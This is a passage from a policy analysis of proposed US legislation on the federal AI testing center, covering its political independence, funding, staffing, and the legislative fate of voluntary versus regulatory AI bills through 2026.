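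The government would have more difficulty if the center had found the same bypass in a model that Anthropic supplied, because it is unclear who owns such a test result. Commerce's lawyers might therefore prefer a tip from another company to a careful test by the government's own experts, which seems a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous.

The same problem would apply to a Homeland Security shutdown order, since the ban binds every federal agency and ordering a company to turn off its model is a form of regulation. The Commerce Secretary could not avoid the ban by sharing the developer's disclosures during the required consultation. Homeland Security could, however, use the incident reports that Lieu's bill requires or subpoena the company's records. It would have better evidence than the export control officials, but gathering it might take too long in an emergency.

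The ban on regulatory use could make it harder to lift a restriction. H.R. 9363 lets developers consent to publication of their information, but not to its use in regulation. On a strict reading, approving a model counts as regulation just as blocking it does, so Commerce could not have relied on the material Anthropic gave the center to show that its new safeguards worked. Anthropic could have sent the same material directly to the export control officials, but a clause letting developers waive the ban would be simpler.

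## Political independence and capacity of the center

The center had no regulatory power in 2026, but the White House still intervened in who ran it and what it published. Gaining that power might not protect it from such intervention, since regulators in the same government have faced similar pressure. The most useful safeguards, such as a duty to publish, do not require regulatory power, but the bills contain few of them. The center is also small, and compulsory reviews would need far more people than it seems to have.

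### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he lost the position within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. Both accounts could be right, since new officials often start work before they finish the paperwork.

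The White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court, according to a Washington Post report summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A Commerce official, however, said the decision was the department's own. One can reasonably argue for keeping a developer's former employee away from tests of that developer's models, but the center could have had someone else oversee those tests. Few people know how to test frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them.

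The department then appointed Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after three months. The department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, though a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, later wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall, but the evidence is much weaker in Fall's case.

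Arvind Raman became the center's acting head three weeks after he started as NIST's director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks". In November, the Associated Press reported that the center still did not have one.

### The halt in published evaluations

In early June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The article's unnamed sources describe a dispute over responsibilities as well as a concern about security. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. White House officials had also told the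 center to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Security concerns can justify removing some technical details from a report or delaying it until the developer has fixed the problem, but neither step requires blocking every report.

Members of both parties objected. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June. In the letter, which his office published, Budd asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

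Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the center could not publish its assessments and why it had lost two leaders. He was especially concerned about Chinese propaganda. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the center was supposed to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reports that it had stopped doing so.

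Some of the center's work continued despite the halt. In July the center and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST has also announced guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems.

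These exceptions make the halt look worse in one respect, because they cover a Chinese model and general advice, while comparable reports on leading American models seem to have stopped. Even if every test were fair, the public would get a slanted picture if the government released mainly the results that embarrassed foreign companies.

### Reporting to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, according to CNA's summary. A month later, two unnamed former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

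The two reports broadly agree, and the first cites a White House official. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but neither report contains evidence that anyone changed a test result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, complained that officials were not explaining decisions of "immense public consequence" to the public.

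Others told the news agency that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason. Around April, Lutnick himself had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

The argument for keeping the center close to political leaders has some merit. When officials were deciding what to do about Anthropic's Fable 5, Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people who had influence with the president. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which probably adds to the institute's influence.

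Britain's institute also publishes critical findings about leading models, which suggests that a tester can be close to political leaders without being silenced, if it can also report to the public. The reported American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and came after the halt in publication. Congress cannot easily check what the White House asks of the center's staff if no document sets out the arrangement.

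### The battery additive affair of 1953

NIST faced a similar dispute in the early 1950s, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. A California company was selling AD-X2, a powder that it claimed would revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau tested the powder and found no benefit. It had no power to ban AD-X2, but the Post Office used its findings in a mail fraud case against the company.

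The company complained to Congress and brought forward satisfied customers. President Eisenhower's new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sympathized with the company. In March 1953 he forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, and told a Senate committee that the bureau had overlooked "the play of the market place".

Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of the bureau's staff reportedly threatened to resign. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April and then permanently in August. That autumn, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported the bureau's work and found that the powder had no merit. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

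Leaving enforcement to a different agency did not protect Astin. The company attacked the bureau because another agency was acting on the bureau's tests. A company facing an export restriction or an emergency order would have the same reason to attack the center, so leaving enforcement to other agencies may not protect the center either.

Astin kept his job largely because batteries were cheap and any competent laboratory could check his work by repeating the tests. A dismissed director of the center would be much harder to defend if the dispute concerned a secret test of an unreleased model, which outsiders could not repeat. Publishing results therefore protects the testers and informs the public.

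### Money and staff

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. This difference probably explains why Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times.

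| Current or proposed funding | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| The center's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with this year's share of the loan | About $15 million |
| Authorized in H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| British institute's budget | About $80 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the center, which is the best recent indication of the center's size. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, so the center probably employs dozens of people. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

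The difference in resources may already affect results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the center. The center may have found some that the companies did not mention. Its discovery of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent showed that it can do this work, but a small staff cannot examine many models in that much depth.

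Kratsios told a House hearing in July that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more at private companies. He wanted experts to come for "tours of duty", which he said would require more resources for the center. Burns was the kind of recruit he described. An expert who saw Burns's dismissal might reasonably hesitate to leave a well-paid job for the center, so political interference also makes it harder to build a capable staff.

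A reputation for impartiality also helps with funding. In ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members requesting money for NIST and the center call NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards. That argument would be harder to make if lawmakers came to see the center as an arm of the White House.

#### What compulsory review would take

A center that had to review every covered model could not choose some to study and postpone the rest, as a voluntary center can. It would also need lawyers to defend its decisions and security staff to protect the developers' secrets.

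Suppose ten developers each release one new model and four major updates a year, which makes 50 reviews. If each review takes six people one month, the center would need 25 full-time reviewers. But developers do not space their releases evenly. If all ten submitted a model in the same month, the center would need 60 reviewers at once. At $300,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $18 million a year, leaving $2 million of H.R. 9363's $20 million for computing power, research and all other salaries.

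The center could manage with fewer people by giving most updates only a brief check, but brief checks are most likely to miss something new, and overworked staff facing a legal deadline would be tempted to rely on the developer's own tests. If the law required developers to give access but didn't require a review of every model, the center would need fewer staff because it could choose which models to review.

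A larger mandate might help the center attract the people it needs. Some experts would prefer a job in which developers had to take their findings seriously. Transformer expects that even H.R. 9363, which adds no regulatory power, would help recruitment by making the center more stable. But the British institute, which has no regulatory power, has hired many more people, which suggests that money and political support matter more.

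A mandate can bring an agency money, though the money may come much later. The Food and Drug Administration had been approving drugs for decades but was still short of staff in 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees. It used the fees to hire hundreds of reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. If Congress gave the center a duty to review models but put off funding it, the center might become less competent at the work it already does.

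### Whether regulators are better protected

The power to punish companies that ignore it does not protect a regulator from the president or a cabinet secretary. The Commerce Department's export control office has binding powers, but in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, unnamed former officials allege that their superiors failed to act on evidence of smuggled AI chips. The department went more than a year without adding a company to its list of restricted buyers.

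The department has defended its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that its agents had investigated for suspected smuggling. According to Lau and colleagues, a spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. On 23 November, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list. Former officials may also have grievances. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that binding authority would make the center more independent of the same secretary.

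The law gives the heads of regulatory agencies little protection from being fired. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal over policy disagreements. But in 2020 it ruled that Congress could not give the same protection to the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because the director ran the agency alone. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, although both members were serving fixed terms.

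None of the main AI bills would put a commission in charge, so any protection from dismissal that commissioners still have would not apply. The American AI Security Act relies on the NSA and the Commerce Department, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on the energy secretary, and the FRONTIER Act on the commerce secretary and an under secretary. A president could probably dismiss any of the officials in charge for an unwelcome decision.

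The center's director might be easier to protect from being fired if the center had no regulatory power. In its 2020 ruling, the Supreme Court left some room for Congress to restrict the firing of lower-ranking officials who have limited duties and do not make policy. A director who only tested models would fit that description better than one who wrote rules or blocked releases. Today's court might not accept this argument, which gets weaker with each power Congress adds.

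Regulatory power would also give people more reason to try to control the center. If the director blocked a release, the developer would lobby the White House to overrule the decision, and its competitors might lobby to uphold it. The White House took a great deal of interest in the center when nobody had to follow its findings, and it would probably take more if the center's decisions could cost a company billions of dollars.

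### Safeguards that do not need regulatory power

Congress could give a purely technical center several kinds of protection. H.R. 9363, the most detailed codification bill, provides a little of each except job security.

| Safeguard | What H.R. 9363 provides | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Job security for the director | Apparently no fixed term or protection from dismissal | The administration could remove another director within days |
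| Publication | The director may publish evaluations | Officials could order another halt |
| Reporting to Congress | An annual report from the Commerce Secretary on new capabilities | The secretary could leave out an awkward finding |
| Funding | $20 million a year authorized through fiscal 2032 | Congress could appropriate less, or nothing |
| A required mission | The director must evaluate AI systems | The director could do very few evaluations |

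Transformer argues that codification would help insulate the center from political influence. Codification would help protect the center from being abolished, but nothing in the published terms of H.R. 9363 would have prevented Burns's removal, the halt in publication or the informal reporting to the White House.

The other bills do not fill these gaps. S. 3952 would restrict who can see developers' confidential content, which would make it harder for the center to publish candidly. The Great American AI Act draft would let the center charge fees, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director.

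A fixed term of five or six years for the center's director would run past a presidential election and make an early dismissal more conspicuous, but it would not prevent one unless the law also limited the grounds for removal. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, another non-regulatory body, has a four-year term, but Trump fired Commissioner Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after a weak employment report. Congress could try to protect the center's director further, for example by allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect and requiring written reasons.

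A multiyear appropriation would make it harder to punish the center for one report. Fees from developers could also help, but a center that depended on them would have a new reason to please developers unless Congress fixed the fees in advance. Even secure funding may not protect the center's staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, but the administration still tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025.

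A duty to publish would address the 2026 record most directly, but it may not be enough. The Pentagon's office for testing new weapons is legally required to put its annual reports online, but it moved them behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent.

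The weapons office has no regulatory power, and its legal duty to report did not protect its public reports. A stronger clause for the center would set a deadline for publishing each evaluation, let the director remove dangerous details from the public version, and require the full version to go to Congress at the same time. Officials could then suppress a result only by breaking the law, and Congress, which can investigate and cut budgets, would know. Joint tests with Britain would also help, because the White House cannot order the British institute to withhold results.

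But a duty to publish could give developers another reason to decline voluntary tests. Congress could reduce this risk by giving developers time to fix a flaw before the center publishes it. If developers still refused, the center would need a legal right of access to continue both testing and publishing its findings.

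## Whether a regulatory role would have doomed the bills

Congress has not enacted any of these bills, voluntary or compulsory, so it is hard to show that giving the center regulatory power would have doomed them. The evidence still suggests that in 2024 such power would have ended whatever chance the Senate bill had. The case is much weaker for 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers and the president will probably be the main obstacle.

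### What could count as evidence

The best evidence would be votes on two versions of the same bill, one that gave the center regulatory power and one that didn't. A vote on an amendment adding that power would be almost as good, because it would show which supporters changed sides. None of the amendments reported from the 2024 and 2026 committee sessions would have added it.

No sponsor seems to have said publicly that the votes depended on the clause denying the center regulatory power. The closest remark came from Babin, the House Science chairman, when his committee approved H.R. 9363 in June 2026. Roll Call reported that he wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", but he was talking about money. If an extra $80 million a year seemed risky to him, regulatory power would presumably have seemed riskier, though that is a guess.

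Committee votes also require careful interpretation. In a voice vote, members call out yes or no and nobody records how each one voted, so a bill can pass with several members against it. Even the unanimous vote on H.R. 9363 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. At the same session, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the Republican majority had threatened to pull a separate bill on data centers if she offered an amendment to it. She did not offer the amendment. If a chairman can keep contested proposals out of a session, a unanimous vote shows only that members accepted the proposals that remained.

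The fate of stronger bills is useful evidence, but most bills fail whatever they contain. The table lists the main proposals for testing or controlling advanced AI, with the voluntary ones first. Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so those from 2024 have lapsed and the rest will lapse on 3 January 2027.

| Bill | Power over developers | Committee and vote | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
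|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178 (2024) | None | Senate Commerce, voice vote | Senate calendar, December 2024; lapsed |
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | None | House Science, approved | Cleared committee; lapsed |
| S. 3952 (2026) | None | Senate Commerce, no reported vote | Introduced in February |
| H.R. 8516 (2026) | None for the center | No committee vote | Introduced in April |
| H.R. 9363 (2026) | None | House Science, unanimous | Cleared committee in June; no reported floor vote |
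| S. 3312 (2023) | Risk assessments and certification for some AI systems | Senate Commerce, voice vote | Cleared committee in July 2024; lapsed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Could block risky models | No committee vote | Introduced in December 2024; lapsed |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Compulsory testing, with fines | Senate Commerce, no reported vote | Introduced in September 2025 |
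| Great American AI Act (2026) | Disclosure and audits, with penalties | Never introduced as one bill | Discussion draft; split into 11 bills |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act (2026) | Audits, penalties and emergency orders | House Energy and Commerce, no reported vote | Introduced in July; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Shutdown orders | House Homeland Security, no reported vote | Introduced in July |
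| American AI Security Act (2026) | Compulsory review before release | No reported vote | Introduced in November |

Committees approved three of the five voluntary bills and one of the six compulsory bills. This is consistent with regulatory power hurting a bill's chances, but the numbers are tiny, and members introduced two of the compulsory bills in the last eight weeks of a Congress, which left committees little time to act on them.

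### Opposition to the voluntary bill in 2024

Cantwell told the Senate Commerce Committee on 31 July 2024 that her bill "does not include any new requirement on companies", according to a transcript on Dailymotion. The bill also ruled out new enforcement authority for the center. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed it anyway. According to MeriTalk, he said the bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political appointees and people from large technology companies.

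Some of Cruz's objections would have applied to almost any center. In his opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he accused large AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government and then applauding the rules those people wrote. He also disliked the link to Biden's executive order, which he said had NIST guide agencies and companies "in developing standards by which to regulate AI". A clause denying the center regulatory power does not answer that complaint, because Cruz was worried about what other agencies would do with the center's work. His worry had some basis, since the Defense Department had already made NIST's security requirements binding on its suppliers.

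Cruz offered several amendments. One would have removed the section establishing the institute, and another would have barred the president from regulating AI "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress", according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Both failed. Committee Republicans mostly voted with Cruz on amendments. But no other senator supported his proposal to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything similar, Axios (2024) reported.

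Cruz continued to oppose the bill even after the committee adopted two of his amendments. Nextgov/FCW's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports that one was against what he called "woke AI" and the other was meant to keep people linked to large technology companies out of AI policy work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, thought the "woke AI" amendment was an enormous concession. IT Brew (2024) quotes him as saying that it "doesn't just destroy the bill" but also guts Biden's order.

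Neither the denial clause nor these amendments won over Cruz, the bill's best-known opponent. The clause may have done more to keep the bill's existing supporters. Three Republicans, Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, had backed the bill alongside Democrats. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had also endorsed it, according to Transformer. Nobody seems to have publicly asked any of these supporters whether they would back a center with power over developers. Meta probably would not have, since it later refused to sign even the EU's voluntary code.

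#### How a bill with broad support died

The Commerce Committee pulled S. 4178 from a planned session in May 2024, so it did not approve the bill until July 31, in an election year. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), published within two weeks of the approval, described passage as unlikely simply because so little time remained. The realistic route was to attach the bill to one Congress had to pass by the end of the year, such as the annual defense bill.

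Supporters still had some reason for hope. A coalition of more than 60 universities, companies and nonprofits urged congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the Congress ended (Public Knowledge, *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*). In the weeks after the election, Republicans were the most optimistic that some version would become law, and Obernolte said he was "very optimistic" (NOTUS, *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*).

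Axios (2024) reported in early December that a deal on AI between Speaker Johnson and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had not materialized in the defense bill. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away after the election. He was not a neutral source, but Axios also attributed the failure to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz. The committee formally sent S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, 11 days after the text of the defense bill became public.

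The shortage of time made the hold-outs harder to overcome. The Senate can overcome a few objectors if its leaders will spend several days on one bill. In December they rarely will, so they rely on agreements that nearly everyone accepts, and a handful of senators can stop almost any bill. Republicans also had good reason to wait, because they were about to take control of the White House and the Senate.

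A regulatory role would probably have hurt the bill's chances. It would have given Cruz more allies and might have driven away Republican sponsors the bill needed. But "doomed" overstates the effect it would have had in 2024, because the voluntary bill was already unlikely to pass and did fail.

#### Regulatory bills that did better

The same Senate committee also approved a bill that would have imposed duties on companies. John Thune, a Republican who became Senate majority leader in 2025, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 3312. Their original version would have required companies using the riskiest AI systems to assess those risks and certify that they met federal standards, with penalties for violations. Cruz tried and failed to narrow the bill, citing its costs and its limits on innovation. The committee then approved it by voice vote.

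On the same day, the committee passed the CREATE AI Act by only 19-7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), even though the bill would give researchers shared computing power and regulate nobody. The comparison is imperfect, because S. 3312 might also have drawn seven opponents if someone had asked for a recorded vote. Still, it shows that the committee in 2024 could approve a bill with duties when a senior Republican had written it, and could divide over a bill without them. The CREATE AI Act also did not get into the defense bill, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025).

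A bill Cruz himself sponsored went much further. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The House passed the bill 409-2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

Cruz had told the committee that AI laws should be "incremental and targeted", and his bill fits that description because it deals with one harm that already has many victims. A frontier AI regulator would have much broader powers and would guard mainly against disasters that have not happened. The act is strong evidence that Republicans did not reject every binding rule connected with AI, but it does little to show that Congress would have accepted such a regulator.

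### Why half of Obernolte's package moved

The closest comparison is between two bills drawn from the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Obernolte is the lead sponsor of both bills, and both deal with advanced AI. H.R. 9363 gives the center no power over developers and cleared committee a week after he introduced it. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, as drawn from the same draft. The FRONTIER Act regulates developers, and no committee vote on it has been reported in more than four months.

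The bills also differ in their timing, in the committee that received them and in how they treat state law, so regulation may not explain their different outcomes.

#### Timing

H.R. 9363 reached its committee in June, with several working weeks left before the summer break. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, just before the break began. The House then met only briefly before leaving again for the election campaign. In September more than 100 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel that second recess and vote on AI safeguards. Saxena reported that Obernolte was by then hoping for a hearing in November.

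This explains most of the delay up to September, even if regulation played no part. It explains less of the delay since then, but more than one would expect from the number of months, because the House was also away for much of that time.

#### Committee jurisdiction

The full draft covered subjects from cybersecurity to classroom teaching, and as one bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. The sponsors split it into 11 bills so that each committee could handle its own subject, and the science bills advanced over the summer. Saxena's article is inconsistent about whether all 11 went through the Science Committee or only those within its jurisdiction. Either way, the FRONTIER Act was not among the bills that advanced.

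The Science Committee oversees NIST and federal research, so a bill to establish a testing center is familiar work. Energy and Commerce covers communications and consumer protection and has many more industries competing for its attention. But it can approve a regulatory bill quickly when its leaders want to, as it did with the Take It Down Act, which it passed 49-1 in April 2025.

Other bills suggest that which committee receives a bill matters a good deal. In April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 8516, a package that would set up the center and combine more than 20 earlier proposals. It had received no committee vote by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers had waited in the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. So a bill with the same sponsor and broadly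 similar aims can stall outside the Science Committee even if it does not create a regulator.

Jurisdiction is partly tied to regulation, though. The House sends bills to committees by subject, and bills that impose duties on companies usually go to Energy and Commerce or another committee that oversees business. If Obernolte had added such duties to H.R. 9363, the bill would probably have needed a second committee's approval, and it might have stalled there even if nobody on the Science Committee had objected. This may be the most concrete drawback of giving the center regulatory power.

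The Science Committee's vote is weak evidence of how members would have treated a stronger bill, because the measures the committee approved that day mostly created research programs and voluntary guidelines. The only dissent was one vote against a bill on teaching schoolchildren about AI and another against a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use.

The June draft of H.R. 9363 would have kept courts from reading it as giving regulatory authority to any agency at any level of government. The committee removed that provision, kept only the denial of regulatory authority to the center's director, and still approved the bill unanimously. The wider denial was evidently not needed to hold those votes, but nobody tested whether the narrower one was.

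#### Preemption

The FRONTIER Act displaces some state laws, while H.R. 9363 does not. This difference may have hurt the regulatory half of the package more than the duties it places on developers did.

The reactions to the June draft, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, show roughly who objected to what.

| Critic | Main objection |
|---|---|
| NetChoice, a technology industry group | Audits could expose trade secrets |
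| Public Citizen, a consumer group | Too few federal staff to enforce the rules |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Preemption |
| Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group | Preemption |
| Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican | Preemption |
| Heads of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions | Preemption, and a "giveaway" to the industry |
| 203 state lawmakers from 42 states | Preemption |

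Only one of these critics thought the draft regulated developers too much. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called preemption the biggest controversy, and Roy called it a "non-starter" in the paper. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already launched ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This list of critics probably understates resistance to regulation, because companies can lobby a committee privately while advocacy groups need publicity. But Liccardo said in September that both safety advocates and large developers supported disclosure and outside audits.

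Two earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws had already failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Cruz had pushed for the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*, and Republican leaders later left a similar measure out of that year's defense bill.

The FRONTIER Act's version is much narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that it stops states from adding duties for developers in only three areas and keeps state rules on protecting children and on how people use AI. That was not enough for Trahan's critics. Her November rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of the month.

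Many companies and Republicans want preemption in return for federal duties, so a bill that imposes no duties doesn't need to offer it. For sponsors who wanted to regulate developers in a Republican House, including preemption angered safety groups, unions and many Democrats, while weakening it risked losing Republicans. The regulatory content of the FRONTIER Act therefore slowed the bill indirectly, though few of the public complaints were about the regulation itself.

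The AI Kill Switch Act helps test this explanation because the dispute over state law has not been prominent for that bill, yet it has also had no reported committee vote. Lieu and Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, so both bills lost the same months to recess. Together, they suggest that a regulatory AI bill was hard to move in the second half of 2026 with or without preemption, but the comparison does not establish how much of the difficulty came from the limited time.

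### What changed in 2026

Republicans have become more willing to sponsor binding rules for AI developers. Each of the four compulsory bills introduced since September 2025 has a Republican lead sponsor (Hawley, Obernolte, Moran or Lawler). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). After the hack of Hugging Face in July, some Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models. This much Republican support would have been difficult to find in 2024.

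The hack cannot explain all of the change, because Hawley had introduced his bill ten months earlier and Obernolte had released his draft with compulsory audits in June. The incidents seem to have sped up a change that had already begun. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members, and Moran is one of its leaders.

However, sponsors do not decide which bills reach a vote. Republicans chaired every committee that received these four bills, and none got a reported committee vote.

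#### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56-44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is expected to become speaker.

In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills and land. The poll result gives Congress a reason to act on AI, but it is not evidence that voters want a federal agency to approve new models.

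Part of the technology industry has adjusted too. Two days after the election, Chamber of Progress, an industry policy group, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

#### The last weeks of the old Congress

Obernolte still hopes to pass something before Democrats take over. In September he said the pieces of his package could be recombined for a House vote in December. After the election he said he wanted it approved before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation").

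Democrats might not help Obernolte, who has worked on these bills for years. They have little reason to accept preemption in December if they can write the House bill themselves in January. Senate Republicans were in much the same position after the 2024 election, and they walked away. Republicans cannot pass an ordinary bill through the Senate alone, so Democrats can make Obernolte wait.

H.R. 9363 on its own has a better chance. It has no preemption clause, every Democrat who voted in committee supported it, and the White House science adviser agrees that Congress should codify the center. Its main problems are limited time and competition for space in the year-end defense bill, to which lawmakers of both parties are trying to add restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

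Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed in the same weeks. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he said, referring to the period between an election and the start of the new Congress. That would be very fast for a bill without a committee vote. Waiting would hurt Lieu less than Obernolte, because Lieu becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January.

#### The president

President Trump has fairly consistently opposed general rules for AI developers. His June order ruled out using its voluntary reviews as a licensing system, and the safety pact he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary too. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported.

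His administration has also opposed a bill by a fellow Republican, Utah state Representative Doug Fiefia. In February it told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia says he withdrew the bill and will bring it back.

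This is probably the best example of White House opposition stopping a popular regulatory bill, but it is not an exact precedent. The White House wants to prevent states from regulating AI separately, so it might accept duties under federal law that it rejected in Utah. The letter also came before the summer's incidents and before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The Anthropic case suggests that Trump's officials object less to using power over developers than to being bound by rules. The president's own Commerce Secretary would decide when to use the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, so the White House might prefer them to a licensing system.

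### Needed in 2024, and needed in 2027

A bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, and which of these is hardest has changed. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the majority party usually needs votes from the other party.

| | Late 2024 | Late 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party controlling the House floor | Republican | Republican | Democratic |
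| Help needed to reach 60 Senate votes | Nine Republicans | At least seven Democrats | Four Republicans |
| President | Biden | Trump | Trump |

In 2024 Biden would almost certainly have signed a bill whether or not it gave the center a regulatory role. The obstacle was opposition from Senate Republicans and the Republican House, and a promise that the center would not regulate mattered to them. That promise was probably necessary for passage, but the bills did not pass even with it.

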